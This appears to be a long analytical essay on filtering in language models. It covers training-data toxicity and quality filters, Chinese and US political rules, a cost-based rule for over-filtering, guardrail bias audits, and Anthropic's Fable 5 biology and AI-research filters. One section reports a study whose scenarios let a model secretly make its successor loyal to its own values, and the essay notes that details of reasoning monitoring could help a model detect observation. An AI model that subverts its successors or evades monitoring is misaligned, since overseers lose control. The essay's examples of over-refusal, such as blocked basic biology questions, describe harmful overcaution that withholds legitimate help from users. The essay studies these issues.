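Before steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with weak steering it was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model. Strong steering noticeably damaged both models' ability to predict ordinary text, while weak steering did much less damage to the 4chan model. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on plenty of abusive text represents abuse more separately from other things, so steering can suppress it without disturbing the rest. Increasing the share of 4chan text beyond 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

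By contrast, hiding medical tokens made refusals easier to teach. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because a model can spot a removed subject by its unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a nasty way.

Developers also disagree about what counts as toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared how filters from published projects handled the same web pages. Of the sentences one classifier flagged, another flagged only 35.8%. One word list mostly caught sexual terms, while another mostly caught words related to race, including "slave", which appears in any history of slavery.

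Feinberg's test suggests filtering offensive text from a model's outputs rather than from its training data. A novelist who asks for a bigot's dialogue has chosen to read it, and a developer can let the novelist loosen the output filter while keeping it strict for a child. Removing offensive text from the training data takes that choice away from both the novelist and the developer, and the experiments suggest that it may not make the model more polite.

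### Quality

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters, and developers have a simpler justification for them, which is that they make the model work better. They don't have to claim that bad prose harms anyone. A developer choosing good text is like an editor choosing articles, and a filter that works serves both users and the company.

Longpre and colleagues tested a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model. The classifier rates a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of web pages raised average performance on question answering by 2.5%, but removing 54% raised it by only 0.7%. Performance on questions about books got worse, even though books were one of the classifier's examples of good writing. Performance on biomedical and academic questions improved the most at the mildest setting, although the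 classifier tends to give technical text low scores. Because the classifier's scores do not predict the result, a developer has to train models with and without the filter and compare them on many subjects.

Quality filtering is also a poor substitute for safety filtering. It made Longpre and colleagues' models more toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier built a filter to select text resembling Wikipedia, and it removed 15% of the sentences they tested but kept at least 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

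### Model behavior

Language models learn about AI from the web, which includes films about computers that turn on people and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will imitate these examples. If they are right, removing such text from the training data would protect everyone a misbehaving AI could hurt.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the baseline. They wrote 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, the model designs its own successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

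On the main set of scenarios, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad action 45% of the time. The team then used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, and a model trained on the rest chose the bad action 31% of the time. For a third model, the team kept all the documents and added invented ones about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text. That model chose the bad action 9% of the time. Filtering and adding documents together worked about as well as adding them alone.

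The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 scenarios for which the team had written no documents. The team's invented documents described situations similar to those in the original test, which might have inflated the first result. The benefit also persisted after later training. When a prompt asked the finished models to behave well, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with added documents chose it 9% of the time.

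Choosing between two written options is very different from working unsupervised for days, and these models were too weak for a more realistic test. Contrary to the theory, a model trained on extra documents about *misbehaving* AIs behaved better than the unfiltered model after the later training. Tice and colleagues think bad behavior may be easier to correct in a model that has seen it, much as Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

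The case for removing this material is therefore fairly weak. Adding good examples works better and leaves the model able to discuss the risks of AI. A broad filter would probably also remove a lot of criticism of AI companies, which those companies might like for reasons unrelated to safety. Tice and colleagues see a better case for a narrow filter. For example, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching.

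### Protection from rivals

A company can copy many of a rival model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for distillation, so developers have a reason to hide it and to block attempts to extract it, as Anthropic does.

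These filters mainly serve the developer and its investors. The public has some interest in them too, because companies will invest less in new models if rivals can copy them cheaply, and because a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that losing to a competitor gives society no reason to interfere unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. That suggests a sensible limit for commercial filters. A developer can fairly block someone who cheats by opening thousands of accounts under false names to harvest answers, but not a student who asks how to train a language model, even if the student later starts a rival company. Anthropic's abandoned plan to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers on building rival models would have gone beyond this limit if its only purpose was commercial.

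A developer could test such a filter by training one small model on answers that got past it and another on unfiltered answers, then comparing the two models. Counting blocked accounts would be much less informative, since the number might fall just because copiers had learned to avoid detection.

### Political direction in China

Governments also use filters to control what people can read and say about politics. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover training data and answers. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a service must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must use lawful training data and retrain models that produce illegal content. A service that could influence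 public opinion also needs a security assessment before launch.

A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for these duties, and a national version took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a developer may not use a data source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", and must have a blocklist of at least 10,000 keywords. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

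The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, audits the models. Its campaign from April to July 2025 made several companies tighten their filters. The 2023 measures were still the basis of the system in September 2026, when Liu, Yu and colleagues published *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time. Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the measures took effect. One Chinese model also misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

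In a more precise test, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition, and made versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. They counted how often four Chinese and four American models refused each version in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
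|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Across all the settings, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organize people in *support* of the government, but only 42% of requests to criticize it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors cared more about collective action than about complaints. Confusion alone does not explain the models' refusals, because three of the four correctly labeled 95% of the criticism as not involving any organizing when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests.

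The refusal figures can also understate the filtering. In Chinese, the models refused less often but avoided the request more often, for instance by directing the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English.

Neither study proves that the regulations caused the refusals. Chinese training data already reflects decades of censorship, and the American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. Whatever the cause, the harm principle cannot justify this pattern. Preventing violence would be a good reason to filter, and "social stability" might sometimes mean preventing violence. But a peaceful petition in favor of the government threatens nobody, so a filter that blocks it mostly serves a ruling party that does not want people to organize.

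Political filtering also occurs outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with questions about 2,371 political figures. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some of the refusals may not be political filtering, because the researchers also counted answers in which a model said it didn't know the person as refusals.

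### Political direction in US federal purchasing

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

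The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to add the principles to their contract policies and to give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation, according to the law firm Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. National security systems are exempt, but OMB encourages compliance for them too, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the rules on to its contracting officers. The OMB guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

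These rules are much narrower than China's. They cover only what the government buys, and a company can sell a different model to everyone else. But maintaining two versions costs money, so a developer might change the model for all its customers to keep one as large as the government.

The stated aim is reasonable, since a civil servant needs accurate answers. The problem is also real, because a model that nobody has filtered for politics may still not be neutral. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and found that the portrayals varied with the developer's region and the language of the question. They also found that values differed among the American models.

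A government can call an answer biased because it dislikes it, and an order that singles out one side's ideas invites the suspicion that this has happened. The matched requests that Liu and colleagues used would be a fairer test. An agency could ask a model for the same speech, summary or criticism with only the party's name changed, then compare the results. It would also have to check the answers for accuracy, because a model can be equally wrong about both parties.

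### Filters that serve two grounds

A filter often serves more than one purpose, and the developer then has to decide which purpose sets its limits. Stability AI faced this choice with Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. It removed every training image that LAION's classifier gave more than a 10% chance of being sexually explicit. This also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, having raised the threshold to 98% for the last part of training.

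If the purpose was to avoid offending people, the original threshold was far too strict. Nudity is legal and easy to avoid, and an output filter that adults could switch off would have been enough. But Emad Mostaque, who ran the company at the time, gave users a different reason. He said an open model should not learn about both children and sexual images, because people could combine them. Because users of an open-weight model can remove any output filter, this risk of serious harm makes deleting even legal images from the training data much easier to defend.

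China's 2025 campaign is another mixed case. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report that companies including 360 had made their models better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Many people would accept a strict filter to keep pornography away from children. But if one classifier applies a single threshold to both categories, a company that lowers it to protect children will also block more political speech. They need separate classifiers, or at least separate thresholds, so that a good reason to block more of one does not lead to blocking more of the other.

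Limits on help with AI research can serve safety, by slowing the development of dangerous systems, or commerce, by slowing competitors. The exemptions are a good clue to which purpose matters more. A safety filter should exempt researchers who work under strong safeguards and restrict those who don't, whether they work for the developer or a competitor. If a filter exempts everyone at the developer and nobody at a competitor, its purpose is probably commercial.

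## Over-filtering: what is lost and how to measure it

Over-filtering means removing or blocking more than a filter's stated purpose justifies. Stability AI's strict filter for Stable Diffusion 2, for example, went too far if its purpose was to avoid offence, but perhaps not if its purpose was to prevent abuse images.

A developer that adds a safety margin deliberately blocks material that is probably harmless, such as a schoolchild's question about nerve agents, because it doesn't trust the classifier to recognize a dangerous request in disguise. This differs from an ordinary false positive, which is an error that a better classifier would avoid.

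Errors and safety margins can both be acceptable. They become over-filtering when the lost material is worth more than the protection, or when the developer could get the same protection while losing less. For example, a developer who removes every page with the word "breast" to keep out pornography also loses a lot of advice on cancer and breastfeeding. A classifier that considers the whole page could avoid most of that loss. A safety margin can also become over-filtering if the developer builds a better classifier but keeps the old margin.

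### Deciding when to block

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore blocks 99 harmful requests and 199,998 harmless ones, so about one in 2,021 blocked requests is harmful.

That ratio looks terrible, but it doesn't prove over-filtering, because a harmful answer may be far worse than an unnecessary block. To compare the two, let p be the chance that a particular request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a good request, and H the harm done by answering a harmful one. If the developer answers the request, the expected harm is p × H. If the developer blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Blocking is better when

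p × H > (1 − p) × B

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × H gives the blocking rule:

p / (1 − p) > B / H

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. For a flagged request in the example, the odds are 99 to 199,998, or about 1 to 2,020. If an unnecessary block costs the user a dollar's worth of time and annoyance, the filter is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does more than $2,020 of harm on average. The table applies the rule to other values of H, with B still at $1.

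| Harm from answering one harmful request | Block if the chance of harm exceeds | Flagged requests (1 in 2,021 harmful) | Unflagged requests (1 in 9.8 million harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 101 | answer | answer |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | block | answer |
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000,001 | block | answer |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000,001 | block | block |

If the assumed harm is $100, the filter is over-filtering, and the developer should switch it off or make it much more accurate. At $10 million, the developer should block every request, flagged or not, which means closing the chatbot. The filter is the same in every row, so the results differ because of the assumed harm.

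For biological weapons, nobody knows H, the expected damage from one harmful answer, to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage. If one harmful answer in 100 million leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, H is $100. If one in a million does, H is $10,000. No experiment can distinguish between chances this small, so a developer who wants a strict filter and a critic who wants a loose one can always choose values of H that support their positions.

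The rule is still useful for checking whether a developer is consistent. A company that blocks requests with odds of 1 to 2,020 of being harmful is acting as if a harmful answer were more than 2,020 times as bad as an unnecessary block. If it turned the same filter off for any large customer that complained, without checking who the customer was, it would be acting as if that ratio were much lower.

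H should also include only the harm that blocking prevents. If a wrongdoer can get an equally good answer from another company's model, blocking prevents very little harm, however dangerous the subject is.

A fallback lowers B, because an honest user gets a weaker answer instead of none. It also lowers H somewhat, because a wrongdoer gets that weaker answer too. Suppose being moved to the weaker model costs an honest user 25 cents instead of a dollar, and the move prevents 80% of the harm that a full block would. The filter in the example is then worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than about $630 of harm, down from $2,020. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify a wider filter than a developer whose model refuses outright. But if the weaker model helped wrongdoers almost as much as the stronger one, the fallback would inconvenience 200,000 people and prevent almost no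 harm.

A single value for B hides large differences between people. Someone who asks about toxins out of curiosity loses little when a chatbot declines to answer, while a doctor with a poisoned patient could lose a lot. Filters also block the same people repeatedly. A biology filter may interrupt a biologist all day and never affect an accountant, but the average over all users will look small.

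### What the C4 blocklist removed

The same reasoning applies to training data, where B is the value of what the model would have learned from a document. Nobody can estimate that value for billions of pages, so researchers instead check whether the documents a filter removed are the kind it was meant to remove.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of C4, the web collection that Google filtered with a list of sexual vocabulary to train T5. It grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by subject and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Some of those pages may have contained obscene language, but a filter that mostly removes pages on other subjects is a poor way to keep out pornography.

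The blocklist also removed pages in some dialects of English much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect, and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of pages in English associated with white speakers.

A high removal rate does not prove that the filter was wrong about that many pages, because the pages may differ in content. Dodge and colleagues read samples of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither sexual nor offensive. Those are serious losses for people looking for health advice or news, but most of the removed pages were the kind the filter was meant to catch.

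*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open training collections and found that African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents. Most of the automated filters tested were more likely to keep text in mainstream white English than text in African American Language. Human judges thought that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 could be inappropriate for a model to produce and could reinforce stereotypes. So even when a filter keeps some text in a dialect, a model trained on that text can still misrepresent the people who speak it.

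Filters are probably not the main reason for the shortage of African American English in training data. Dodge and colleagues found that the dialect made up 0.07% of the C4 dataset after filtering. Without the blocklist, the share would have been only about 0.11%, because the collection had so little of the dialect to begin with. A developer who wants a model to understand the dialect well would have to add text written in it as well as fix the filter.

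### Who disappears under different filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier also used their comparison of published filters to see which groups of people each filter removes text about. They identified the people named in five samples of about 100,000 web pages each and looked up each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that a filter removed.

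| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (used for C4) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
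| Quality: similar to popular web pages | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers. The profanity classifier removed Western women about four times as often as Western men. But these filters removed very little text. If the removal rates apply equally to every mention, the sexual word list would lower women's share of the people named from 21.5% in the unfiltered samples to about 21.2%.

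The quality filters removed far more text, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The stricter one would raise women's share to about 24.7%. Combining it with the sexual word list would probably still leave women with a larger share than before filtering, though with far fewer mentions of everyone. The ranking of groups by how often they are removed also changes from filter to filter, so a developer can learn little about a whole pipeline's effect by testing one of its filters.

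### An audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026 Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to output filters. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, picked out sentences that mentioned someone's gender or origin, and ran them through seven systems. Four were training-data filters: the slur list, the sexual word list, the toxicity classifier from the open Dolma collection, and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The other three were ready-made output filters, or guardrails: Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and the academic MD-Judge.

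Here are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Sexual word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
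| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The sexual word list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people about one and a half times as often as sentences about cisgender people. They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. But the slur list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people, HateBERT flagged almost nothing, and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than those about men (23.8% against 31.3%), so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that every filter and guardrail over-flags marginalized groups.

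These rates are also far higher than they would be on ordinary web pages, because the audit calculated them on 72,659 sentences that, according to the paper, at least one filter had already flagged. (That description can't be exactly right, since the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%.) In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the same sexual word list removed at most 4.2% of sentences about any group. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the audit's 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. So the audit does not show that Qwen3Guard would block two thirds of ordinary sentences about transgender people.

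Selecting the sentences this way could also exaggerate the differences between groups. Pornographic sites often use words for transgender people as labels. If many of the sentences about transgender people came from such sites, an unbiased system that accurately detected sexual text would still flag those sentences more often than sentences about other groups. To show over-filtering, the researchers would have to compare how often each system flags acceptable sentences about each group.

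The results by region need the same caution. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions and 6.5% for Western Europe. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the Central America sentences, and the sexual word list flagged 99.3%. Rates so close to 100% suggest that many of these sentences came from similar pages, perhaps from the same few advertisers. Bias against the whole region seems an unlikely explanation, because the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences.

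The audit gives stronger evidence about how much the systems agree with each other. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each scored about 0.5 with the sexual word list, and Llama Guard scored about 0.25. All three agreed only weakly with the other filters. Although a guardrail, unlike a word list, can take context into account, it may often repeat the list's mistakes instead of correcting them. A developer that uses both may then lose the same material twice, first from what the model learns and then from what it may discuss.

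#### What the human readers thought

Two undergraduate linguistics students interning with the research team read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove the document. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The study can't show that nine in ten removals are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Obvious pornography and hate speech are therefore probably underrepresented. The students also judged single sentences, while a data filter usually removes a whole document. Two students can't represent the people whom filters affect. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they kept most of the sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues describe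 the exercise as a first pass.

The students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information, a reason they gave 76 times. One such sentence explained how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it. The Dolma classifier flagged the sentence as toxic, and Qwen3Guard marked it "controversial" under unethical acts. The students also wanted to keep 54 sentences because the sentences expressed a political view. One was a complaint that Democrats were using asylum to bring in voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the filters did.

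A filter can over-filter and under-filter at the same time. All four filters passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets, and MD-Judge found 2,948 sentences with toxic or demeaning content that none of them caught.

Some cases had no right answer without a stated purpose for the filter. The students wanted to remove 41 sentences because the sentences treated sex workers as objects, but wanted to keep 22, including an advertisement for call girls, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A developer that filters out advertisements for illegal services would make a different choice from one that filters out insults. A better study would state what the filter is for, draw a random sample from everything it removed, and recruit enough readers to report the errors for each group separately.

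### Why benchmarks can miss the loss

None of these audits involved training a model, so they can't show that the missing text made any model worse. Developers can point to evidence that losing such text doesn't matter much. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, removing more than 8% of the documents barely changed the average score on general tests.

This is good evidence against a broad loss. The web is very repetitive, so a model can learn grammar, arithmetic and common facts from the pages that remain. If filtering out a tenth of the data had damaged general reasoning, test scores would probably have fallen.

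Overall test scores are much less likely to show a severe loss in a small subject. Suppose five of a test's 1,000 questions are about tropical diseases. If filtering lowers a model's accuracy on those five from 80% to 25%, the overall score falls by less than 0.3 percentage points. A developer would reasonably dismiss that as noise, but a doctor using the model in a malaria clinic would notice the loss at once. Overall figures can hide the loss of a dialect in the same way. If a dialect makes up about 0.1% of a collection, removing 42% of it removes only about 0.04% of the whole.

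Most benchmarks also use standard English and questions with short answers. They don't test whether a model understands a patient who describes symptoms in African American English, or whether it can write about a transgender politician without treating the subject as sexual. Developers choose many quality filters because they raise benchmark scores, so those scores are poor evidence that the filters kept material the benchmarks don't cover.

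There is some direct evidence that models get worse for the affected groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of making a language model less toxic. The models became worse at predicting text, especially text that was in African American English or mentioned minority groups, compared with text in white-aligned English. The paper traced this to toxicity datasets that often labeled harmless mentions of these groups as toxic. The models were small and old, and some of the methods changed how the model generates text instead of its training data, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

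The best test would be to train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compare them on the subjects and dialects that lost the most text. People who depend on those subjects should help write the questions, since a malaria doctor, for example, will know which mistakes matter. If the filtered model does just as well, the developer can defend the filter much better than with a general benchmark.

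### How Claude Fable 5's biology filter changed

The performance lost to an output filter is easier to measure than the loss from filtering training data, because the same model can be tested without the filter. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with looser ones for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The difference of about five percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance on those tasks. A similar comparison on everyday biology questions would show much more about the biology filter's effect than the number of blocked requests does.

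When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives two reasons the company no longer thought a narrow filter for weapons questions was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. They did better than specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

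Anthropic reported that all of Fable 5's filters together affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes millions of people who never ask about biology, so it is a very poor measure of how the filters affected biologists, who would have been sent to the weaker model most of the time.

The August revision, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mainly helped people asking everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and also gave clinicians more support. If the new classifier still catches every request the old one correctly flagged, about 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were on requests Anthropic now considers safe for Fable 5 to answer.

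Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is accurate, the fall across all biology-related fallbacks may have been smaller. The company also gave no absolute numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless requests the filter still catches.

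A filter can also block fewer requests because its developer changed the policy, rather than because the classifier became more accurate. With Fable 5.1, programmers could expect around 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filter, partly because Anthropic decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier filter had blocked. Users benefit in both cases, but only better accuracy lets a developer reduce false positives without accepting more risk.

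#### Was the launch filter too broad?

Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that it would otherwise have had to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. This argument is fairly strong because the fallback, Opus 4.8, had been the company's best generally available model until Fable 5's release. Compared with a delay, biologists lost almost nothing, since they could still do everything they had done the day before, while programmers and lawyers got a better model.

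Users lost quite a lot under the launch filter compared with a more accurate one, and Anthropic chose both the launch date and how early to start work on the better classifier. A filter that catches "What is protein?" is much broader than any plausible weapons risk requires. The launch filter seems defensible as a safety margin for two months, but it would have become over-filtering if Anthropic had kept it after building the better classifier.

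Filtering is harder to judge for professional research, which the revision deliberately left out, because both the possible harm and the value of the lost answers are large. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. But it also reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of the company's own drug design work about tenfold, and that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15%.

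For a scientist who could use those abilities to develop a medicine, B might be thousands of dollars per request instead of one dollar. If B were $10,000, a filter as accurate as the one in the invented example would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer did more than about $20 million of harm. A pandemic weapon could do that much harm, but justifying the filter for the scientist requires a much stronger claim than justifying it for a curious teenager.

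#### A complaint from a researcher

Filters can still catch ordinary research after such revisions, and sometimes they get stricter. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which a researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models about a method that makes it easier to find the DNA of whatever is infecting a patient. Saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open the human cells in the patient's sample, and an enzyme then destroys the human DNA.

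Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick gave its report 75%. The open-weight models also answered, and the best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek each got 85%. This was one question, graded by the person who wrote the prompt, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is best. But it does show that a filter can block useful diagnostic work that anyone can get help with elsewhere, and for the same reason the block would have prevented little if the request had been dangerous.

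The researcher also complains that Claude's filters are erratic. In the same week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short, fixed-length stretch of DNA) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A safety margin ought to cover the material closest to the danger first. A filter that blocks a basic term but allows questions about dangerous viruses is making errors, and widening it would not make it much safer.

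### Access for verified users

Developers can reduce over-filtering without loosening the filter for everyone by verifying who is asking, which lowers p in the blocking rule. A question about making a virus grow faster may be alarming from an anonymous account but routine from a vaccine laboratory, and the developer can answer the laboratory while keeping the same estimates of B and H.

Anthropic promised a program of this kind for biologists when it launched Fable 5. By September 2026 it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Participants could use Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stayed in place. At that time, only a set of US organizations had access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the program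 as recently expanded and invites organizations in biomedical research to apply.

Security professionals have a similar program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and a security team can apply for the one that suits its work. This is a sensible way to limit risk, because a company that only checks its own code does not need a model that will write attacks.

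Verification can't remove the risk entirely. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who would presumably have passed any credential check. A verified account can also be stolen or shared. The developer still needs to monitor what approved users do, though it can investigate a suspicious request instead of blocking thousands of harmless ones.

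The program also doesn't help people who can't get in. A student, a retired virologist or a small laboratory may have good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Scientists outside the United States may have to wait for an agreement between a company and a foreign government, even though the next outbreak may well start in their country. The filter is as broad as before for these people, so a developer that counts only complaints from approved users would underestimate how much legitimate work it still blocks.

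## Hidden criteria: what can be concealed and whether it can be defended

A scientist who gets a poor answer because of a filter can try another model, apply for verified access or complain, but only if they know about the filter. Developers can hide five different things about one:

1. The rule, which sets out what the filter should catch. In early 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had an unannounced instruction to ignore certain sources critical of the company's owner.
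2. The threshold, and the examples that show what the rule means in practice. Google wrote that it had removed "harmful" text from the training data for its Gemma model, but not what it counted as harmful.
3. The act of filtering in a particular case. Claude Fable 5 launched with a filter that weakened some answers without telling the people who received them.
4. The true reason. A US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 cited national security but gave no details.
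5. The party who asked for it. In 2021 US officials privately pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19, and most users learned of this only from later lawsuits and investigations.

It also matters whether people know a secret exists. In *Legal Secrets* (1988), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a secret shallow if outsiders know they are missing something, and deep if they have no idea. A bank's fraud rules are a shallow secret, so customers can complain about them, which they couldn't do if they didn't know the rules existed.

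### Fable 5's invisible limits on AI research

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards. On page 13, the company wrote that it had limited the model's help with developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Its examples were building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure to train a model across many computers, and designing machine learning chips.

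Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quotes the passage at length in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models.

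This filter made Fable itself give a weaker answer without notifying the user, whereas Fable's other filters gave notice and switched to another model. Anthropic listed three ways of weakening the answer: changing the prompt, steering the model while it writes, and retraining a small part of the model.

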